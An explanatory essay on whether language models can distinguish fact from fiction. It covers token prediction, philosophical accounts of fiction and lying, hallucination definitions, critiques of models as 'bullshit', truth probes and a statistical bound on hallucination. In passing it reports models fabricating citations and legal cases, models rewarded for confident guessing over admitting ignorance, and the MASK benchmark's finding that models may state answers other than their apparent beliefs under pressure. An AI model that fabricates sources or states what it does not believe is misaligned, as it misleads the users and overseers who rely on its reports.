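# Whether language models can tell fact from fiction in the text they write

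## How a language model writes, and what counts as fact, fiction and fabrication

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text is likely to continue. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models and use the same procedure to answer questions, summarise documents and write stories. They write fluently but sometimes give a wrong date, cite a book that does not exist or quote a remark that nobody made. Researchers usually call such errors hallucinations. Critics often make the broader claim that language models cannot tell fact from fiction.

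Whether the critics are right depends on what a model does when it writes and on what "fact" and "fiction" mean. Those meanings are less obvious than they look, because the same untrue sentence can be a mistake in an encyclopedia but not in a novel.

### From prompt to output

Take a user who types "The author was born in" and leaves the model to finish. The program first cuts this prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; here each of the five words probably makes one token. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, describe what happens next in a transformer, the design behind most current models. The program turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from those of the layer before. The vector for the last token draws on all the earlier tokens, so by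 the final layer the vector for "in" reflects the whole phrase. From it the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

which makes every probability positive and the total equal to 1.

Suppose "the" gets 9 per cent, "a" gets 5, "London" 4 and "Chicago" 2, while thousands of other tokens share the rest. The user named no author, so no continuation is correct, and the figures only reflect how such sentences usually continue. If the prompt were "Jane Austen was born in", most of the probability would fall on the few tokens that lead to Steventon, Hampshire or 1775, because a model's probabilities also hold a great deal of information about the world.

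Decoding is the procedure that picks one token from these probabilities. The simplest version always takes the most probable token. Others draw at random according to the probabilities, so "London" would come up about one time in twenty-five, and developers can adjust how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The program then adds the chosen token to the prompt and repeats the computation until it picks a special token that marks the end. Every step can work correctly and still give the user "The author was born in London in 1961", a well-formed claim about no particular person.

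The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over a very large collection of text and compare its prediction at each position with the token that follows. They adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is about 0.7 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.01. The formula is the same for a sentence from an encyclopedia, a novel or a forum for conspiracy theorists. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of research on fact-checking, points out that models absorb inaccuracies and fiction alike, with no explicit mechanism for telling truth from falsehood. Training does indirectly favor sensitivity to the kind of text, because text often contains clues to its source that help predict what follows. For example, a page that opens with "Once upon a time" continues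 differently from one that opens with a case number.

Removing false sentences from the training text would not prevent the errors. In *"Lying" in computer-generated texts*, the computer scientists van Deemter and Reiter imagine a medical system that has learned from text in which "and sneezing" often follows "coughing". The system may describe a patient as coughing and sneezing when the patient is only coughing, even if every sentence it learned from was true.

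Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers show the model example conversations and reward the answers that people or automatic graders prefer, until it behaves as an assistant. Given "The author was born in", a base model finishes the sentence, whereas an assistant may well ask which author the user means. It may also reply that it does not know, which researchers call abstention. Post-training changes the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, but the model still writes one token at a time. This is one reason some philosophers argue that even a polished assistant is indifferent to truth.

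### Asserting, lying and pretending

If "The author was born in London in 1961" refers to a particular person, it is true if that person was born there and then, and false otherwise. Whether it is a lie or fiction also depends on how someone presented it.

In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, the philosopher John Searle (1975) compared a New York Times report with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which a second lieutenant potters about a garden near Dublin in April 1916. Both writers use words in their ordinary senses, but only the reporter makes an assertion. In doing so, she commits herself to its truth and to believing it, must be able to give evidence or reasons for it, and should not be telling readers what is already obvious. On Searle's account, Murdoch pretends to assert, with no intent to deceive, as a player of charades pretends to be Nixon. Conventions she shares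 with her readers suspend the usual obligations.

For Searle, then, nobody can identify fiction from the words alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) reaches much the same view after considering features such as footnotes, verb tense and free indirect discourse, in which a third-person narrator slips into a character's own voice. Writers of both fiction and nonfiction use each of these. Such features may still make fiction likely, which is very useful to a system that learns from the statistics of text. A model can pick up cues that usually separate novels from news, though they don't guarantee that a text is one or the other.

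Lying is different again, and Marsili (2024), in *Fictions that don't tell the truth*, compares two families of definitions for it. Both require a speaker to state something they believe is false. One adds that the speaker intends the hearer to believe it; the other adds that the speaker genuinely asserts it. Under either condition, Jorge Luis Borges wasn't lying when he began a story by saying that he had been a proconsul in Babylon. Neither type of definition requires the statement to be false. A man who tries to send a colleague to the wrong room, but has mixed up the rooms, has still lied even though he may have accidentally told the truth.

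Both definitions require the speaker to have beliefs. Philosophers dispute whether language models do, so "lie" is a poor default word for a model's mistakes. A person can still lie by passing on model output they know is false.

Searle's account of fiction is also hard to apply to machines, since it depends on the author's intentions. If a model has no intentions, a bedtime story that it writes for a parent is not fiction on his test, unless the parent's intentions count instead. Kendall Walton's theory handles this case better. Children in a wood may agree that tree stumps are bears, and from then on a stump behind a bush makes it true in the game that a bear is hiding there, even though the stump has no intentions. Walton (2013), in *Prop Oriented Make-Believe, Metaphor, Fictionalism*, calls such objects props, real things that settle what is true in the make-believe world. As the Stanford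 Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, a text is a work of fiction if its function is to serve readers as a prop that directs what they are to imagine.

The drawback of Walton's theory is its breadth. He accepts that some vividly written histories count as fiction under it, and that natural cracks in a rock could too. Critics such as Gregory Currie answer that an exciting history is still a history, which seems right. Even so, Walton's question of whether readers are supposed to believe a passage or imagine it is the practical one to ask about machine-written text.

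A claim can also be true within a story. "Holmes was a brilliant detective" sounds correct and "Holmes was a plodding policeman" does not, although Holmes never existed. David Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, explains the difference by an unspoken prefix, "In the Holmes stories …". To decide whether the prefixed sentence is true, he considers possible worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact. On his first analysis, a claim is true in the fiction if some such world where the claim holds differs less from the actual world than any such world where it fails. Arthur Conan Doyle never mentions Holmes's liver, but it is true in the stories that Holmes had one, because a world where he lacked one would differ needlessly from ours. The stories leave open whether his liver was of average size.

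This counts too much as true in a story. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at Austerlitz, then it is true in the Holmes stories that he did. Lewis's second analysis measures distance from what the author's community openly believed. That excludes the hair count, but, as Walton objected, it makes God exist in every Victorian novel that doesn't address the question. Walton regards such principles as rules of thumb, and perhaps nothing better is available. They are good enough to show that claims about a novel can be right or wrong, so a model can make factual errors about fiction too.

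### Hallucination and fabrication

A fictional statement is a statement about an invented world that the speaker offers, or the audience understands, as invented. An example is "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean", said of the town in the cartoon SpongeBob SquarePants. A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or unsupported and that a model presents as fact. A model can present a statement as fact without intending to, if the context, such as a question about history or a request for references, leads a reader to take the statement as an assertion. A fabrication is a hallucination that invents the thing it cites, such as a quotation, a source or a person. If a model's biography of a novelist says she was born in London when she was born in Leeds, that is a hallucination. If the biography also cites a memoir she never wrote, the memoir is a fabrication.

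Researchers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, though the meaning of the two terms has shifted. They come from work on tasks such as summarising, where the model has a source text to follow. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something that cannot be confirmed from it. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) still uses the terms this way. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples about Paris. If a document puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the summary puts it in Rome, the error is intrinsic; if the summary adds that Paris has Europe's largest rainforest, it is extrinsic. An extrinsic addition in this older sense might be true, such as a correct mention of the Seine in a summary of an article that left it out.

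Most requests to a chat assistant come with no source text. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, therefore redefines an intrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data. It separates both from factuality, meaning correctness by some established outside source. Its examples, which take December 2024 as the present, show how far the three standards can differ.

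| Request and answer | Consistent with the input? | Consistent with the training data? | True of the world? | Verdict of Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about the latest Summer Olympics, a model with data up to September 2023 answers Tokyo, 2021 | Yes | Yes | No | Factual error, no hallucination |
| Asked the same question, a model answers Cape Town | Yes | No | No | Extrinsic hallucination |
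| Asked about "Storyhouse", a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, a model praises its collection | Yes | No | No | Extrinsic hallucination |
| Given a document that puts the 2024 Games on Mars, and asked where the document puts them, a model answers Paris | No | Not at issue | Yes | Intrinsic hallucination |

The last row shows a hallucination that is factually correct. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) has a similar case, in which the input document dates the founding of Google to 2001 and the model answers 1998, the real year. The answer counts as a hallucination because the user wanted to know what the document said, and the model misreported it.

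Separating hallucination from factuality helps people who want to repair models. Training a model to abstain when it is uncertain reduces hallucination without adding to its knowledge, while giving it fresh documents corrects out-of-date facts. But the new definitions are poorly suited to the question of fact and fiction. Bang and colleagues do not count an output as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, and training data contain novels and many popular misconceptions. If a model listed Sherlock Holmes among the real detectives of Victorian London, sixty Holmes stories could count as support, even though this is exactly the mistake that critics have in mind. The data also include many pages that describe Holmes as a character, and the stories, read properly, may never have supported the claim, but reading them properly already requires telling fact from fiction.

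Outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, so *HalluLens* uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for what the data contains and made-up names for what it cannot contain. As *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes, the definition researchers choose shapes what their test measures, and a hallucination rate means little without its definition. Anyone studying fact and fiction needs the broad definition, in which "extrinsic" covers conflict with the training data or with the world. It includes both the "Parisian Tiger", an invented animal supposedly hunted to extinction in 1885 that *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives as an example, and Holmes presented as a historical detective.

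### Hard cases

"Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street" has at least three uses. When Conan Doyle wrote it, he asserted nothing, but he made it true in the stories. As a quiz answer it is true, because Lewis's prefix, "In the Sherlock Holmes stories", is understood. In a register of the street's former residents it is false, and a model that entered it there would be hallucinating. So if a researcher shows a model the sentence without context and asks whether it is true or false, the question is ambiguous and either answer is defensible.

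People can also mistake Holmes for a real person. According to the Conan Doyle Estate, Doyle and his publishers received many letters from people convinced that the detective could solve their problems. When the building society Abbey moved its head office to 219–229 Baker Street in 1932, it had to employ a full-time secretary to answer mail addressed to Holmes. Some of the letter writers may have been pretending, as Walton's children do with their stumps, but it would be hard to tell from the letters alone.

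An invented court case in a legal brief is a clear example of fabrication. Lawyers use briefs to make assertions to a judge, and they cite cases so that the judge can find the evidence. A lawyer who copies an invented case from a model's output without looking it up, believing it is real, has not lied. But the lawyer has still broken Searle's rules for assertion, which require anyone who asserts something to be able to supply evidence for it. A lawyer who knew that the case did not exist would be lying under both of Marsili's definitions. The same problem has occurred in consulting. In 2025 Deloitte gave the Australian government a report that cited nonexistent academic sources and quoted words that a federal court had never written. It later submitted a corrected version.

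If the same invented case appears word for word in a courtroom novel, it is not an error. Searle determines what an author is committed to by asking "what counts as a mistake", and a novelist who makes up a precedent has not made one. Neither has a model that invents a case because a user asked for a courtroom scene. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* accepts that creative writing may need such additions, provided they introduce no false facts. That condition is too strict for a novel, which consists mostly of false facts. The invented case becomes dangerous if someone later copies it from the scene into a legal brief.

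A historical novel mixes factual and fictional statements. In *War and Peace*, as Searle notes, Pierre and Natasha are invented, while Russia and the war against Napoleon are real. Marsili takes a sentence from the Waterloo chapters of Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables* that describes Napoleon as an artillery officer, and supposes that Hugo had written the opposite to mislead his readers. Philosophers' intuitions differ on whether this would be a lie, so Marsili asks whether the speaker could take the claim back without contradiction. A historian could not, but Hugo could reply that he had added the detail for colour and never meant that it was actually true. The excuse might be feeble, but it would be coherent. Marsili concludes that the sentence would be misleading but not a lie.

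The conventions that separate history from fiction also change over time. Tacitus put invented battle scenes into his histories. Stacie Friend, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, points out that such embellishment was once normal in histories but now counts against a work being history at all. A model learns from texts of both periods. In a historical novel about Napoleon, true and invented sentences appear side by side in the same voice, and the model would have to draw on other texts about him to tell them apart.

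A parable is an invented story that teaches a serious lesson. Showing that no such traveller was robbed on the road from Jerusalem to Jericho would not refute the parable of the Good Samaritan. Searle holds that important works of fiction carry messages that are "conveyed by the text but are not in the text", and readers can dispute such a message as they would any other claim. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, suggests that a story can teach by presenting a proposition that people already have plenty of evidence for but had never thought to ask about, and then "to ask the question is to know the answer". He warns that people also store up misleading evidence, so a story can lead them to believe a falsehood in the same way.

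Myths are even harder to classify. The narratology article *Fictional vs. Factual Narration* considers the objection that they do not fit the division between fact and fiction, and answers that all human communities nonetheless seem to separate serious talk from playful pretence. A model can be wrong about such texts even if their status is unsettled. For example, the Gospel of Luke does not name the innkeeper in the story of the Good Samaritan. If a model gives the innkeeper a name and attributes it to Luke, it has fabricated that detail, whether or not the story happened.

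### What "distinguish" can mean

The claim that language models cannot tell fact from fiction conflates at least four abilities, each of which needs its own kind of experiment.

- Judging a statement. A user puts "Jane Austen was born in London" to the model and asks whether it is true.
- Keeping to fact when fact is asked for. A user requests a biography of Austen, and the model has to produce true sentences of its own, or abstain where it lacks the information.
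- Carrying an internal signal. The vectors inside the model differ in some regular way between true and false statements, whatever the output turns out to be. Researchers look for this with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to read truth or falsity from the vectors.
- Learning from fiction without taking it for fact. After training on the Holmes stories, the model answers questions about Holmes correctly and does not count him among the dead of Victorian London.

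A model may have one of these and lack another. Bao and colleagues used probes to pick out the more reliable of a model's own answers, so the model's vectors contained information about truth that the model had not fully used in choosing its words. The signal is not equally reliable in all models. When they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, the probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and succeeded on all six with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, from 2024.

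A model's success at judging statements is also weak evidence of how accurately it writes. A model judging a statement can read the whole sentence, but a model writing a biography must choose each token before the rest of the sentence exists. The same model could mark "The author was born in London" as false when a user asks about it and still write it in a biography.

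## The argument that language models cannot tell fact from fiction

Linguists, computer scientists and philosophers have each made a case that language models cannot tell fact from fiction. Put together and written out in steps, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers train a language model only to predict text.
2. The patterns of text do not mark which statements are true.
3. So nothing in the model tracks truth.
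4. So the model cannot separate fact from fiction in what it writes.

Here, a model "tracks truth" if something inside it varies reliably with whether a statement is true. Of the two best-known versions of the argument, one starts from what text contains and the other from what developers design the models to do.

### Stochastic parrots

The first version of the argument comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which warns about the costs and harms of ever larger models. They treat a language as a system of signs that each pair a form, such as the word "dog", with a meaning. Training text contains only the forms, so they argue that a model trained on it has no access to meaning, however well it continues a sentence. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how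 those forms usually combine. They call it a "stochastic" parrot because chance plays a part in what it repeats.

Bender and Alexander Koller had argued for this view of meaning earlier, using a thought experiment that Brett Reynolds retells in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026). Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the messages and tries to impersonate one of them. It has never observed either island, so Bender and Koller hold that its replies remain disconnected from what the two people are discussing.

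Bender and colleagues argue that a language model's output seems to make sense because readers supply the meaning. People understand language by working out what a speaker believes and intends, and they do this even when reading strangers' writing. Bender and colleagues give the example of a passage about the Russian mercenary company Wagner, written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. It includes a biography of the company's leader, with a year of birth, a seat in parliament and a series of military commands. The passage reads like a reference work, but on their account it doesn't express anyone's beliefs or intentions.

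"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concludes that generated text is not grounded in an intention to communicate, a model of the reader's mind or a model of the world, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This is a good reason for the first two claims but a weaker one for the third, since a system might learn a good deal about the world from text that nobody addressed to it. The paper also cites experiments in which models exploited accidental cues in tests of language understanding. Those experiments tested models from around 2018 to 2020 and cannot settle what later ones have learned.

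### Bullshit in Frankfurt's sense

In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, published a paper called "ChatGPT is bullshit". They take the word from Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which defines it by indifference to truth. Unlike a liar, a bullshitter need not misrepresent the facts or his own beliefs. Frankfurt writes, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." He lets people think he is telling them how things are, when he does not care whether what he says is true.

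Hicks and his colleagues distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Hard bullshit is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do. Soft bullshit lacks that intention and requires only indifference to the truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, its design shows that they are to produce text that passes for human writing.

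"ChatGPT is bullshit" acknowledges that a rock has no intention to convey truths either, but replies that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like assertion, and that its makers designed it to be convincing. The paper's case for hard bullshit is more speculative. It treats the function of imitating a human speaker as something like an intention to pass for one, and the paper admits that this depends on disputed theories of mind.

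Hicks and his colleagues also object to the word "hallucination", because a model produces its false sentences by the same process as its true ones. On their view, a correct answer is therefore bullshit too. This makes their thesis a poor argument for line 4, because a system could be wholly indifferent to truth in their sense and still make very few mistakes. They grant that true sentences will tend to be more probable than false ones if human writers are more accurate than chance, and that a bullshitter can be right more often than not.

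Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, accepts the comparison with human bullshitters but doubts that Frankfurt's definition fits a machine without a mind. If a model has no intentions, it arguably says nothing, just as wind in the trees that sounds like "shhh" tells nobody to be quiet. The model then cannot be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Fisher therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" without reference to attitudes, as answering a request for facts without having assessed the content of the answer for truth or falsity.

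On this definition, a model can stop bullshitting. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. ChatGPT described a misstep at a garden party in the summer of 1992, with press photographers and a good-natured smile. In November it replied to the same prompt that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher notes that other users were still getting false accounts from similar prompts, so the episode illustrates how a model could stop but isn't evidence of a lasting fix. A system that checks its drafts against outside sources, or retrieves its answer from them, would no longer count as bullshitting, even if the sources were poor and the answer wrong.

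Fisher assumes that plain next-word prediction involves no assessment of truth, "as far as we know". If a model did assess a statement internally before producing it, the model might pass the test without any outside check. Under this definition, part of the dispute is therefore a question for people who study how models work internally.

The charge of bullshit does not apply to much of what a chatbot writes. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out that nobody expects an apology to track truth as an assertion should, so Frankfurt's exact complaint does not apply to it. Fisher says the same of stories that users request. The charge therefore depends on a difference between asking for facts and asking for fiction, and a model that responds appropriately to each request is sensitive to at least that difference.

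### What training rewards

Premise 1 describes pretraining accurately, and the models that Bender and colleagues discussed in 2021 were trained mostly that way. Today's assistants also go through post-training, where the reward can depend on whether an answer is true. For example, if a developer sets arithmetic problems and rewards only correct totals, training pushes the model toward those totals even if people on the internet give different ones.

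The argument can also depend on how models are trained. *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies Frankfurt's idea to the training process, arguing that rewarding assertions for appearing convincing, regardless of their accuracy, yields "bullshit without bullshitter". A grader who has no time to look up a citation may well prefer an answer that has one to an answer that admits ignorance. Brett Reynolds likewise predicts that feedback from human preferences will improve how well a model converses before it improves the accuracy of its answers.

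Defenders of the argument could therefore replace premise 1 with the claim that developers train a model first to predict text and then to win approval. They would need to add that approval does not depend on truth. This is quite plausible for the biography of an obscure novelist but much less so for arithmetic, and its plausibility will vary by developer.

### Whether text marks what is true

Premise 2 is correct if it means only that nobody can tell whether a sentence is true from its probability alone. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) argues that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. The exact population of a small village in 1871 is an improbable string of digits, even when the figure is true. The saying that people use only ten per cent of their brains is false, but it is probable text because it is so familiar.

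The argument needs the stronger claim that no pattern in text correlates with truth, and the same paper gives a reason to doubt this. It proposes that truth is associated with stability, so people should judge a statement by whether it holds up across relevant changes of environment. The melting point of lead, for instance, should be the same in a chemistry textbook, a plumber's manual and the report of a court case, whereas a rumour tends to change with the teller. If this is right, text contains evidence of what is true, spread over many contexts. Fiction makes the proposal harder to apply. Sherlock Holmes's address is the same nearly everywhere, which makes it more stable than many facts, so a test of stability would have to include contexts such as a street register, where Holmes does not appear.

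There is also a reason to think that training on prediction could make a model use such traces. Take van Deemter and Reiter's example of "coughing and sneezing". Suppose that half of all coughing patients also sneeze, that each patient's record lists the symptoms correctly, and that 95 per cent of the doctors' notes agree with the record. A model that ignores the record can do no better than to give "and sneezing" a probability of 0.5, for an average penalty of −log 0.5, or about 0.69. A model that gives a probability of 0.95 to whichever continuation matches the record has an average penalty of

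−(0.95 × log 0.95 + 0.05 × log 0.05) ≈ 0.20

Training would strongly favour the second model, although nobody rewarded it for truth, because the doctors mostly wrote what was true. If the notes came from a forum where everyone claimed to be sneezing, the same training would favour a model that ignored the record and wrote "sneezing" every time. Real training text includes both kinds of writing. Researchers have examined models' internal activity to find out how far the truthful kind leaves traces that a model can use.

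Brett Reynolds distinguishes between derivative and live answerability. Over many years, doctors adjusted thermometers, thresholds and estimates of normal body temperature against one another, and what people now write about fever reflects those corrections. A model trained on that text can benefit from them, and Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. Live answerability is stricter, because it requires that a new mismatch with the world be able to affect what the system produces now.

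A laboratory with a calibrated instrument can write "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" because of what is in the sample, and later checks can expose a mistake. A model working from text alone writes the same sentence because such numbers are usual in laboratory reports. Premise 2 is therefore close to true about a new sample, but probably false about fever. For some tasks, a system that can search documents, run code or read an instrument has sources that can correct it as it works. Brett Reynolds expects each method to help only where it supplies what the task lacks, so retrieval would help most with missing records, and comparing a model's own answers would help most with incoherence. Reynolds leaves these predictions for others to test.

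### Concern for truth and information about it

If premise 2 held in its strong form, line 3 would follow, because a model cannot learn from text what text does not contain. Critics often argue from premise 1 alone that truth plays no part in what a model does, because its only task is prediction. They confuse having no concern for truth with having no information about it. A bookmaker may care only about profit and still know a great deal about which horses are fast, because setting profitable odds requires it.

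In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue that some recent arguments against the possibility of beliefs in language models rest on a philosophical mistake. They say that in many contexts a system should be expected to track the truth in order to accomplish other goals. They also report that two methods for reading beliefs from a model's internal activity failed to generalise in very basic ways. They consider whether language models have beliefs to be largely an empirical question.

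A small model called Othello-GPT shows that it is unsafe to infer what a model contains from the task it was trained on. Researchers trained it only to predict moves in the board game Othello, as sequences of tokens. They then found a representation of the board inside it, and when they altered that representation, its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The model had seen only the moves, as the octopus sees only the messages, but it had learned something about the board they described. However, a list of Othello moves determines the position of every piece, whereas no collection of text determines where every novelist was born. The result refutes the general claim that prediction cannot produce a model of anything beyond the tokens, but it does not show how much of the world a chat assistant represents, or how accurately.

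Not everyone accepts this reply. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that if models have any implicit beliefs, they are about statistical correlations between tokens, because developers train them on these correlations from start to finish. Othello-GPT is a problem for this view, since its training was also entirely about tokens. The paper's thesis is also hard to use against chatbots, because a sentence has to mean something before it can be false. If a model's outputs are strictly meaningless, it has never made a false statement about Jane Austen, and the complaint about fact and fiction has to become a complaint about what readers take from the text.

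Other philosophers have argued that the outputs are meaningful. Among the replies Reynolds surveys, Mandelkern and Linzen hold that the histories of words can determine what a model's words refer to, and Attah rejects the argument from communicative intention. Reynolds accepts these replies for the sake of argument but observes that they do not address error, because a system can refer to Jane Austen and still have no way of finding out that it has given the wrong town as her birthplace.

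Some researchers now measure a model's honesty separately from its accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines honesty as agreement between what a model states and what it appears to believe, and accuracy as agreement with the facts. To establish an apparent belief, the researchers check whether a model answers related questions consistently, and they found that larger models did so more often. A model can still repeat the same mistake in every answer. But if it consistently gives one answer and then states another under pressure, more information would not fix the problem.

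*Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes a Bullshit Index to measure how indifferent a model is to truth. The paper also counts evasive wording and misleading partial truths as bullshit, even where no sentence is false. If indifference comes in degrees, critics cannot infer it from the training method and have to measure it in each model.

### From tracking truth to writing truly

Line 4 does not follow from line 3 without further argument, because "separate" can refer to several abilities. A model with no general signal of truth might still recognise the opening of a novel from its style, and so avoid treating that novel as news. It might also copy its answer from a reliable document.

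Conversely, a system may have the correct information and still produce something untrue or incomplete. Van Deemter and Reiter describe software that summarises information about sick babies for friends and relatives, and suggest that it probably should not tell a grandmother with a heart condition that the baby may die. Its summary would mislead her by design, so it would not show whether the system could tell a true prognosis from a false one. Researchers therefore have to find out why a model produced a false or misleading sentence before they can treat it as evidence that the model cannot tell fact from fiction.

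### Models as players of roles

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023, published in *Nature*) gives a different account of false statements. It starts with one way to turn a base model into a chatbot, in which the developer inserts a hidden text before the user's first message. Rather like the opening of a play, this text describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The model continues the script. If the user asks for the capital of France, the model produces "Paris" because that is what such a character would say.

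The model does not start with one fixed character. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a performer in improvised theatre, and illustrate the point with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that has supposedly "thought of" an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, because there never was a particular object. In the same way, they argue, the base model is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice behind its characters.

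They list three reasons why a person might say something false: sincere error, deliberate deception, and a propensity to make things up. Only the last applies literally to a chatbot because, in their view, it has no beliefs or intentions of its own. But it can play characters that have them, and its falsehoods can then resemble errors or deception. For example, a model that cannot look anything up, and whose training ended before Argentina won the World Cup in 2022, may name France, the 2018 winners, as the current champions. This looks like an honest mistake, and it is what one would expect from a system playing a knowledgeable person in 2018.

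Regenerating the reply should help separate such cases. The model would probably name France each time, but an invented book title would probably change, like the object in twenty questions.

This account includes the critics' claim that a model has no concern for truth, but it undermines the rest of their argument. Shanahan and colleagues attribute the answer "Paris" to the many statements of that fact in contexts where accuracy matters. Their explanation assumes, contrary to premise 2, that text carries usable signs of such contexts. They also say that the underlying system has at least the combined capacities of all the characters it can produce. If one of those characters can give accurate answers about French geography, the information must be in the system, contrary to line 3. As for line 4, whether the system keeps to fact would depend on the role it is playing and on whether it has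 the information the role requires.

The account is limited by its focus on the base model, since post-training may make one character so dominant that it is less apt to describe the model as many characters. It is also hard to refute, because almost any output fits some character. It does not excuse the falsehoods either. An actor who plays a doctor asserts nothing to the audience, who know they are watching a play, but a user who asks a chatbot about a dose of medicine has not agreed to watch a performance. And if a model takes on a conspiracy theorist's role, it becomes unclear whose view of the truth its internal states should reflect. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) investigates this complication experimentally.

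### Which premises need experiments

Premise 1 is a matter of record, since anyone who knows how a developer trained a model knows whether prediction was the only task. Whether the model's output counts as bullshit, and whether its internal states count as beliefs, depends largely on definitions. Deciding the strong form of premise 2 requires experiments that test whether models can learn from text a difference between true and false statements that holds on new subjects. Line 3 also requires experiments, in which researchers look inside a model and then alter what they find, as they did with the Othello board. Each ability that line 4 rules out needs a separate test.

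## Why training produces plausible falsehoods

Indifference to truth would explain why a model doesn't try to avoid false statements, but it doesn't predict how many the model will make or on which subjects. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical account that partly predicts both. The four researchers, three of them at OpenAI, argue that pretraining leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that such statements survive post-training because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

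"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses a birthday as its main example. In May 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai and his three co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

### The Is-It-Valid problem

The proof excludes gibberish and covers only plausible strings, meaning texts that someone might well write, such as "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29". Every plausible string belongs either to V, the set of valid strings, or to E, the set of errors. For the study of hallucination, E contains every plausible string with at least one falsehood, and "I don't know" counts as valid.

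Let p(x) be the probability of a string x in the training text, and q(x) the probability that the model gives it after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, so p(E) = 0, where E is the set of false strings. They want to bound err = q(E), the probability that the model generates a false string.

Kalai and colleagues approach the question through an easier task, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem. The task is to sort valid strings from errors. Each string has a 50% chance of being a valid one drawn from the training distribution and a 50% chance of being an error, with every error equally likely.

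A language model can classify the quiz items without being prompted, because it assigns a probability q(x) to every string x. The rule labels x valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and labels it an error otherwise. This threshold is the probability each error would get if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors. For one person's birthday, with 364 wrong dates, it is about 0.0027. The share of quiz items that this rule mislabels is err_iiv, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

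### The bound

For any model and any error-free training text, Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors. The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability under the model and the total probability in the training text, counting only strings to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. In general, a model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often they are right.

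The proof covers both ways the rule can mislabel a quiz item. One is accepting a false string, which happens only if the model gave that string a probability above 1/|E|. The quiz draws the same string with probability 1/(2|E|), because errors make up half the quiz. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The rule can also reject a true string, which happens when the model gives a low probability to something that does occur in the text. If δ is small, the model gives the low-probability strings about as much total probability as they have in the text. True strings can account for little of this probability, since there are at most |V| of them and each has at most 1/|E|. The rest must fall on errors. Both subtracted terms come from this step.

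Take a model that mislabels one birthday item in ten, so that err_iiv = 0.10. There is one right date for every 364 wrong ones, which makes |V|/|E| about 1/364, and let δ be 0.01. Then

err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 1/364 − 0.01 ≈ 0.187

At least 18.7 per cent of the birthday statements this model generates will be false. If "I don't know" counts as a second valid answer for each person, the minimum drops to about 18.5 per cent.

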